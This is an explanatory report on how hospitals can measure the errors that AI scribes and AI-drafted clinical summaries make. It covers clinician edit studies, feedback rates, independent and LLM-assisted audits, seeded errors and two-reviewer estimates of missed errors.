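Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in how carefully physicians review them. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be worth investigating, but it could result from a better model rather than less careful review. Recording how long each note stays open would help a little in telling these apart. At four words a second, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a physician who signs it after ten seconds can't have read most of it. A long time is weaker evidence that the physician read the note, because they may have been on the phone while it was open.

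### What clinicians change in scribe notes

In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the final notes. Across 62,811 pairs of note sections, clinicians had deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and reworded 52,542.

These totals aren't error counts. A deleted sentence could have been unsupported or just repetitive. An inserted sentence could restore something the scribe omitted, or it could add reasoning that the scribe couldn't have recorded because the doctor never said it aloud. The software also matched only sentences that stayed fairly similar, so a thoroughly rewritten sentence counted as one deletion and one insertion.

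The study focused on hedging, the use of words such as "may" or "likely" to express uncertainty. In the reworded text, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The wording became less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516.

Part of this shift may be due to length. The reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, leaving room for more hedging terms. On those averages, hedging terms per 100 words rose only from 2.9 to 3.0. The researchers' word list also included "or" and "if", and one of the most common swaps, from "or" to "if", may have nothing to do with doubt.

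Some substitutions clearly express more doubt, such as the 71 cases where clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly". If the doctor had mentioned a diagnosis only as a possibility, "likely" was an error and the edit corrected it. But clinicians in earlier interviews described hedging as ordinary medical style and a form of legal protection. The hedging study by Zhou and colleagues doesn't assess which drafts were wrong, so we can't tell from its results which edits corrected errors and which were habit.

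Other edits are more obviously about style. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians replace everyday wording in scribe drafts with clinical terms. For example, a doctor who changes "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" has replaced three words without correcting an error.

Edits do contain information about errors. A related study from the Irvine group, which the hedging paper summarises, found that clinicians edited largely to improve clinical accuracy and add detail relevant to their specialty. A hospital could better estimate the number of corrected errors by counting only edits that change a fact, such as a dose, a diagnosis or who said something. That count would still exclude errors that clinicians left in.

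Less editing doesn't mean fewer errors either. In the NYU study of hospital summaries by Small and colleagues, residents edited the AI versions less than the physicians' versions, but the AI versions ended up slightly less accurate.

### How far a draft is from the doctor's own reply

In the Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used old messages to predict how much clinicians would edit a draft. Their data were 146,000 portal conversations from January 2020 to September 2024, made up of patients' messages and the replies clinicians wrote. They trained models on about 144,000 of these conversations and tested drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages each.

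For each test message, software compared an LLM's draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and calculated two proportions:

precision = share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply

recall = share of the clinician's reply that is already in the draft

Low precision means the clinician would have to delete a lot, and low recall means they would have to add a lot. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a score of 1 would mean no editing.

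Three small models without special training averaged a precision of 0.07, a recall of 0.26 and a combined score of 0.10 on the test set with replies from paid experts, who had time to write an ideal answer. Taken literally, these figures mean a clinician would delete 93% of the draft and have to add 74% of the final reply. When the researchers compared only themes, such as medication questions or follow-up plans, the score was 0.58. The drafts often covered the right subjects, but their content was quite different from the experts'.

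A low score shows that a draft differs from one clinician's reply, but two good replies to the same message can differ greatly. The researchers therefore had three experts answer the same 40 messages to measure how useful one clinician's reply would be as a draft for another.

The score also weights dangerous and harmless differences equally. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's failure to ask about pregnancy is potentially serious, but the score would have been equally low if the physician had preferred to offer her an appointment.

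A draft's errors can improve the score when the clinician's reply contains the same errors. If both gave outdated vaccination advice, for example, the software would predict less editing.

Dartmouth reports that adapting the models to clinicians' ways of communicating can improve accuracy by 33%. In the paper, that figure is a relative improvement in the matching scores, so it doesn't mean the drafts had a third fewer factual errors. The researchers plan to study how long doctors spend editing drafts. The results so far support the claim that clinicians would have to rewrite much of what these models produce, which matters for workload. These results can't be used to estimate p, the number of errors per draft.

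### Hospital summaries at Stanford

Stanford researchers asked physicians to rate unedited AI summaries in a pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafted the hospital course every night using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pilot ran on one ward from August to October 2025 with 11 hospital physicians. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

The tool drafted summaries for 384 discharges, and the physicians used AI text in 219 of them (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They rated 88 of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 had potential for mild harm, though the physicians thought it unlikely in nine cases. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives 21 summaries with potential for mild harm, but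 that would bring the total to 110 instead of 100.

The summary rated as having potential for moderate harm said that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the nine-day course was already complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because the patient had an unrelated condition. Two independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk, so its harm rating depended on who assessed it.

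Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the feedback could make the drafts look better than they were. If 20% of the used summaries and 50% of the unused ones had omissions, for example, omissions would appear in about 24% of the summaries with feedback but about 33% of all 384 summaries. Physicians may also have ignored drafts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having already written their own.

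TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's conclusion that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". This was bound to be true of the omissions in the feedback, because physicians could report only those they had identified. The study has no count of the omissions that physicians missed.

Computer logs give another reason for caution about the physicians' impressions. According to TechTarget, nearly a third of clinicians estimated that the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary. The logs showed that a summary typically took only 10.7 minutes before the pilot and 7.8 minutes during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

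Harvey and colleagues found a similar mismatch between reported and logged time in Hawaii. Of 79 clinicians, the number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. Among frequent users, logged after-hours work fell only from 27 to 24 minutes a day, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey also included less frequent users, so the two results aren't fully comparable. But if clinicians misjudge how long they spend on notes, they may also misjudge how many errors they catch, and those estimates can't be checked against a log.

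### Fifty thousand visits and 467 comments

Hospitals can also wait for clinicians to report problems. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted through the Abridge app between June 2024 and October 2025. The data cover 50,123 visits with 470 physicians, who commented on 467 of those visits (0.93%). Only 55 physicians left any comments, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

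The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings and removed 77 that weren't about safety. Of the 390 that remained, the largest group (18.5%) was about medication errors, such as wrong doses or unclear instructions for tapering a drug. The next largest (17.2%) was about sleep medicine, seemingly because one sleep specialist commented often. A hospital that ranked specialties by number of complaints could therefore wrongly conclude that the scribe was bad at sleep medicine.

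Dai and colleagues reasonably describe the comments as signals that safety problems exist. They point out that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, so a note with no reported errors may still have contained some.

The way hospitals ask for feedback has a large effect on how much they get.

| Source | How clinicians gave feedback | Share of AI text covered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
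| Taylor and colleagues, scribe notes | Requested ratings, with reminders | 4.7% of 7,545 notes | A problem in 32% of rated notes |
| Harvey and colleagues, scribe notes | Survey on note quality | About 2% of more than 25,600 notes | 21% of surveyed notes needed no editing |
| MedAgentBrief, hospital summaries | Feedback form with each draft | 26% of 384 discharges | Omissions in 25% of rated summaries |
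| Dai and colleagues, scribe notes | Optional comments in the app | 0.93% of 50,123 visits | A safety-related comment on 0.8% of all visits |

Physicians at UC Davis found a problem in about a third of the notes they rated. At another hospital system, where comments were optional, the rate was about 40 times lower. The comparison is rough, because the two hospital systems may have used different products and physicians might not bother to comment on minor problems. Still, one scribe is unlikely to have been 40 times more accurate than the other, so most of the gap is probably due to q, the share of caught errors that someone reports.

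Clinicians' feedback can still support some conclusions about types of error. Omissions were the most common problem at both UC Davis and Stanford. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts, and found that the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Omissions are probably even more common than these reports suggest, because they are harder to notice than false statements.

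Rare but dangerous errors also turn up in comments. One chart summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". A single report like that justifies warning other users or asking the vendor for a fix, whatever the error rate.

### When recorded errors fall

The recorded error rate is p × c × q, where p is the rate of errors in drafts, c is the share of those errors that clinicians catch, and q is the share of caught errors that they report. If p and q stay the same, the recorded rate falls when clinicians catch fewer errors. If clinicians report everything they catch, each error in a draft is either recorded or left in the signed text. With p fixed, any fall in the recorded rate then means an equal rise in the rate of errors left in signed text.

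Suppose a hospital introduces an AI scribe that makes 0.10 errors per draft. Clinicians catch 60% of the errors at first, but only 30% after a year of mostly good notes.

| Situation | Produced (p) | Catch rate (c) | Recorded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Same model, weaker checking | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Better model, same checking | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
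| Worse model, weaker checking | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.105 |

The recorded rate halves from 0.06 to 0.03, while the remaining rate rises from 0.04 to 0.07. The hospital would see the same halving if the vendor had supplied a model that made half as many errors, but the remaining rate would then have fallen to 0.02. Recorded errors can fall even when the model gets worse, as in the last row, where signed documents contain more than twice as many errors as at launch.

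Managers who take the lower recorded rate as proof of a better scribe might then add appointments or stop reminding staff to check. Clinicians who hear that errors are rare might check even less carefully. Less checking would lower the recorded rate further, to zero if nobody checked at all. If the catch rate fell to 15%, for example, the recorded rate would halve again, to 0.015 errors per document, and 0.085 errors per document would remain.

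Training can produce the opposite pattern. If the hospital then trains its clinicians until they catch 60% of errors again, recorded errors double from 0.03 to 0.06, while remaining errors fall from 0.07 to 0.04. Anyone who judged the training by the number of error reports would wrongly conclude that it had failed or that the scribe had become worse.

A rise in reports doesn't prove that the training worked. If clinicians still caught 30% of errors but went from reporting half of them to reporting all of them, the recorded rate would double from 0.015 to 0.03. The hospital would have better data, but patients would be no safer. To tell whether clinicians were catching more errors or just reporting more of them, the hospital would need an estimate of p or c from another source, such as an audit by outside reviewers.

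### Which parts of the loop have evidence

The arithmetic of the loop is certain, but its assumptions about how people behave have much less support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinicians leave many errors in drafts | Observed in Biro and colleagues' simulation with seeded errors |
| Clinicians correct errors without reporting them | Inferred, though 415 of the 470 physicians in the Abridge data never commented |
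| Clinicians check less as a tool proves reliable | Observed in experiments with other kinds of automation, inferred for clinical text |
| Managers or clinicians relax because recorded errors are low | Inferred |
| Recorded errors rise after training because people look harder | Inferred |

The third step is the most important, and testing it requires data from many months of use. The UC Davis pilot lasted two months, the Hawaii pilot three months, and the Stanford pilot ten weeks. The Abridge comments cover 16 months, and Dai and colleagues saw no strong tendency for them to come early or late in each physician's use of the scribe.

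If physicians had become steadily less careful, or had grown tired of reporting, their comments should have become rarer over time. The lack of an obvious decline is only mild evidence against this, because so few physicians commented and because a decline in checking could have been hidden if the scribe also made more errors or physicians became more willing to report them.

Harvey and colleagues cite a one-year follow-up at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, in which scribe users saved 15,700 hours of documentation compared with non-users. Documentation time includes writing and checking, so the savings could stay the same or grow while clinicians spent less and less time on review. The total therefore can't settle the question either.

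A hospital could look for the loop by following the same clinicians from launch and recording their reading time, edits and catch rate every few months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30%, it would need about 40 known errors at launch and another 40 later, or somewhat more if each clinician reviewed several of them. At 0.10 errors per draft, someone other than the clinician who signs the notes would have to find every error in about 400 drafts each time.

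## Error rates drawn from independent audits

In an audit, someone other than the signing clinician compares a document with the recording, transcript or record it was based on and counts the errors. Auditors have more time than clinicians and don't have to rely on memory, so they can find errors that clinicians neither corrected nor reported.

Auditing a visit note takes four steps:

1. The auditor looks for support in the transcript for each statement in the note. This finds unsupported statements, wrong details and wrong attributions.
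2. The auditor lists the facts in the transcript that belong in a note and looks for each one. This finds omissions.
3. The auditor decides which discrepancies count as errors and how serious they are.
4. A second reviewer checks these decisions, or repeats the work without seeing them.

An audit of unedited drafts estimates the produced error rate, p. The estimate is still a recorded rate, because auditors also miss errors and sometimes count things that aren't errors. To estimate how many errors remain after clinicians have reviewed the drafts, someone has to audit the signed notes as well.

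*Validating Digital Scribes*, a 2026 scoping review, found ten studies that compared AI notes with clinicians' own notes, but only three that also looked at AI drafts after a clinician had edited them. When a clinician accepts a draft unchanged, every error in it goes into the record. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an Australian hospital trial, found that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without changes.

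### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released *One note in three*, a preprint on three commercial ambient scribes. They ran the same 142 consultations through all three: 57 recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios written by the researchers. One scribe produced two versions of each note, bringing the total to 565 notes. The notes date from June and August 2026.

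AI models did nearly all the reviewing. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one kind of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately examined each of those 5,898, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

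The models upheld 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). Different passes often found the same mistake, so the number of distinct errors was lower, between about 265 and 529 (0.5 to 0.9 per note), depending on how the researchers grouped the findings.

Many of the errors read like ordinary documentation. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

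The 31.3% isn't an estimate for any particular clinic. The rate ranged from 43.4% of notes for the British recordings to 13.5% for ten scenarios written by a researcher who didn't know which kinds of error the others were trying to provoke. The scribes also had no patient records and sometimes invented the patient's name and sex, which a hospital's record software would supply. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

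Two clinicians checked samples of the models' work without knowing what the models had decided. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. In total, they accepted 45 of 46 items. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may just tend to agree when shown a possible error. If so, the clinicians checking this audit showed the same over-reliance as clinicians reviewing AI drafts.

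The authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo doesn't sell scribes, so it had no product of its own to promote, but it benefits if hospitals believe that scribes make many errors and that counting them takes special tools. The authors have released their prompts, the names of the models and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts, but not the scribes' notes. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but can't fully check the counts.

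### How the instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instruction to reject anything defensible. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, using the same evidence and settings. The new instruction was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

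| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, and neither figure is wrong. The lower figure is closer to the share of notes with a serious, hard-to-dispute error, and the higher one is closer to the share that a strict colleague would want to change. Swapping one model for the other doubled the share of faulty notes, even with the same instruction.

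A catch rate also depends on the standard. The strict review upheld 134 findings in these 115 notes, and the looser one upheld 1,023, including all 134. Suppose clinicians had corrected 100 of the 1,023, including 80 of the 134. Their catch rate would be about 60% by the strict standard and 10% by the looser one. Clinicians who fix serious errors and ignore small ones would therefore score much higher if auditors were instructed to apply the strict standard.

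Human auditors disagree about standards too. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) describes a doctor's note in which reviewers had marked several statements as incorrect. The study's lead clinician found nothing wrong, because the statements were conditions the patient hadn't named but the doctor had reasonably inferred. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which ten clinicians judged whether possible documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

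### Why audits disagree about omissions

In most published audits, omissions are the most common type of error, but their share varies widely. In the scribe test by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Fox and colleagues cite shares of 76.3% in a 2025 test of five scribes by Anderson and colleagues, and 86.3% in a study of notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. In Fox and colleagues' own audit, omissions were only 23.1% of the findings.

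Some of this variation reflects real differences between products. The same people reviewed both scribes that Biro and colleagues tested, and the scribes' error rates still differed by 29 percentage points.

The low figure for omissions in *One note in three* is probably due more to the instruction given to the models. Upholding a possible invention only requires checking that the fact isn't in the transcript, but upholding a possible omission requires judging that the fact belonged in the note, which is easier to dispute. The models upheld 24.6% of possible inventions and 6.1% of possible omissions. They also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers rechecked.

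The error rate an audit finds also depends on the source the auditors use. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories, in which patients showed some details rather than saying them. With video, the scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 items, of which 10 (22%) were omissions. With sound alone, it omitted 358 items, and these made up nearly nine in ten of its errors. An auditor who had only the sound recording couldn't have found most of those omissions, because nobody had said the missing facts aloud.

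Audits also differ in whether they count notes or sentences. *One note in three* found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians at UC Davis reported in their own drafts, so the disagreement shrinks when both studies count notes. Fox and colleagues report that doctors who labelled 12,999 sentences for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study with links to a scribe vendor, found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If every sentence in a 30-sentence note had that same independent risk, 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination.

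Ontario's auditor general reported results by product. Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), a blog post about the official report, says that 20 AI scribes approved by the province each processed two simulated consultations. Nine scribes invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health. These figures show that the problems are common across vendors, but not how often a given scribe makes a mistake.

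Reviewers can also rate a note highly even when they find something missing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and rated their notes good to excellent, despite persistent omissions.

### A fourfold gap between software and clinicians

Fox and colleagues summarise an August 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who all worked for the vendor of the AI scribe they were evaluating. The preprint covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians without its help found errors in 6.2%.

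It is tempting to divide one figure by the other and conclude that clinicians catch a quarter of errors. That works only if the software was right about every note. Other assumptions give very different answers, even if everything the clinicians found was a genuine error that the software had also found:

| Assumption about the software | Notes that really contain errors | Share of those that clinicians found |
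|---|---|---|
| It found every faulty note and raised no false alarms | 24.4% | 25% |
| It found every faulty note, but half of its alarms were false | 12.2% | 51% |
| It was right only where clinicians agreed with it | 6.2% | 100% |
| It raised no false alarms but missed half of the faulty notes | 48.8% | 13% |

A difference in definitions could explain the whole gap. When Vachhani and colleagues stopped counting reasonable inferences as errors, the share of faulty notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. That is also about a fourfold difference, and it wasn't caused by anyone missing errors.

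The figures also count notes rather than individual errors, so a clinician who finds only one of a note's three errors still counts as having found a faulty note. Judging notes for a study differs from signing them at work, where clinicians may remember the visit but are usually in more of a hurry.

The gap shows that a hospital would measure a much lower error rate if it asked clinicians to count errors than if it used this software. To learn which count was more accurate, someone would have to compare the transcripts with the notes on which the two disagreed.

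Clinicians and software may also detect different problems. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared clinicians' comments on scribe notes with automated error rates for the same notes. Notes that clinicians criticised for omissions or hallucinations didn't have higher automated rates of those errors than other notes. Of the types of complaint tested, only complaints about several diagnoses under a single heading matched the automated results.

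### How AI drafts compare with physicians' own writing

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors clinicians make when they write the text themselves. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that nobody has yet established whether scribes are safe, and that doing so requires comparing patient outcomes between scribes and other ways of taking notes.

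*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is the most careful comparison of error counts. It used 100 hospital stays of three to six days from 2019 to 2022. For each stay, the researchers took the physician's narrative from the discharge summary and used GPT-4 Turbo to write another from the patient's notes. Physicians who didn't know which was which checked both against the notes and scored the potential harm of each error, and of each narrative as a whole, from 0 to 7.

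| Average | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| – omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| – inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| – hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The AI summaries had 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries, mostly because they left more out. A typical error was equally dangerous in both, but the AI summaries scored higher for overall harm, perhaps because they had more errors. Both overall scores were below 1, the level for emotional distress or inconvenience. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, and some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since doctors sometimes know things about a patient that nobody has written down.

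The researchers did the analysis in July 2024, so the 2.91 doesn't describe current models. The comparison also isn't quite like-for-like, because the physicians' summaries were finished documents and the AI's were unedited drafts. To match the physicians' 1.82 errors per summary, reviewers would have had to catch 37% of the AI's errors without adding any. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' portal-message simulation caught about a third. At that rate, the reviewed AI summaries would have had about 1.9 errors each, almost the same as the physicians' summaries. But most of the AI's errors were omissions, so reviewers might well have caught fewer.

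Results for visit notes are mixed. UW Medicine (2026) describes a study by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. HealthDay's *ACP: Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that raters who didn't know who had written the notes gave the clinicians' higher scores in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' 20.3.

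These scores measure quality rather than count errors, and scores of this kind can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study that used the original version of the scale on 220 emergency department notes and found almost no correlation between two raters' scores (0.07). Inconsistency between raters is still unlikely to explain a gap of more than 23 points.

*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a preprint from Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, reports the opposite result. Across 49 real encounters, the scribe's unreviewed notes did better than the notes clinicians wrote by hand at the time. The studies may disagree largely because they used different kinds of comparison notes. Clinicians who write up a recording for a study can concentrate on the note, while those who write by hand in a working clinic also have patients to see. A hospital should compare its scribe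 with the notes its own clinicians were writing before, since those are what the scribe replaces.

### Auditing the draft and the signed note together

None of these audits measures how many errors clinicians catch. The most direct way to measure this is to audit each draft together with the signed version of the same note. Suppose auditors find 80 errors in 200 drafts. In the signed notes, 32 of those errors are gone, 48 remain, and the clinicians have added 8 new ones. The catch rate is 40% (32 of 80), but the number of errors has fallen by only 30%, from 80 to 56.

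Independent audits measure how clinicians handle real errors in their everyday work, as in Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes. A hospital has to plan ahead to keep the original draft and the recording after the clinician signs. The auditors also need a way to ask clinicians about additions that aren't in the transcript.

An error can disappear for reasons unrelated to checking. A doctor who deletes a long paragraph to shorten the note also deletes any mistakes in it, and the audit counts them as caught. Counting them this way is fine for estimating how accurate the record is, but it overstates how well the doctor notices errors.

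### Planting errors

Seeded errors, as in Biro and colleagues' portal-message simulation, give a catch rate that doesn't depend on an auditor finding the errors.

It is hard to plant errors that resemble the tool's real ones. Omissions are especially hard to plant because a fact removed from one section may still appear in another, as happened in the omission test by Fox and colleagues.

Researchers could instead use real errors that an audit has already confirmed. Fox and colleagues suggest giving clinicians the notes from *One note in three* and recording which of the 618 findings they catch at a realistic speed. These are errors that scribes actually make, but the clinicians would have no memory of the consultations. Researchers could address this by having each clinician see an actor playing the patient before reviewing the note.

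### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Auditors can also estimate how many errors they have missed by having two people review the same drafts independently and compare the errors they found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 38 different errors (30 + 20 − 12). B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B is just as likely to find the errors that A missed, then B's 20 errors are 40% of the total, which must be 50:

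estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors both found = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **A missed it** | 8 | 12 (estimated) | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 |

About 12 errors in the drafts remain undetected. A caught 60% of the errors (30 of 50) and B caught 40% (20 of 50).

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If 10 errors had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 60, and with 15 it would have been 40. The reviewers also have to agree on what an error is. If 6 of the errors that only A reported weren't really errors, the estimate would drop from 50 to 40.

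The bigger problem is assuming that the reviewers miss errors independently. Some errors are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard. Two doctors who read the same note without the transcript will both notice an impossible dose, and both will probably miss a blood thinner that the note omits.

In the next table, the reviewers do miss errors independently within each type, but one type is much harder to find.

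| Type of error | Errors in the drafts | A finds | B finds | Both find (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Subtle | 80 | 12 | 8 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **20** | **12** |

The two lists are the same as before, with 30 and 20 errors and 12 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 50. But the drafts contain 100 errors, 62 of which are on neither list. A's real catch rate is 30%, half the calculated 60%.

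The same problem can arise when auditors compare drafts with signed notes, with the clinician in the place of A and the auditor in the place of B. If the auditor finds 20 errors and the clinician corrected 12 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, even though the true rate may be 30%. An auditor who misses the same subtle errors as the clinician will always overestimate the clinician's catch rate.

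Independence also fails when the auditors look for different errors. If A checks mainly medications and B mainly the patient's history, few errors will be on both lists and the estimate of total errors will be too high.

Calculating separately for each type of error helps. In the table, this would correctly give 20 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. But with only about one subtle error on both lists, the estimate for subtle errors would be little better than a guess, so a hospital would need a much larger sample. It also helps if the reviewers work from different sources, for example if one was at the visit and the other has the transcript.

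Planting a few errors in the drafts before the audit would show what share of errors the auditors miss. If they found nine in ten planted wrong doses but only one in six planted omissions, the hospital would know its count of omissions was far too low.
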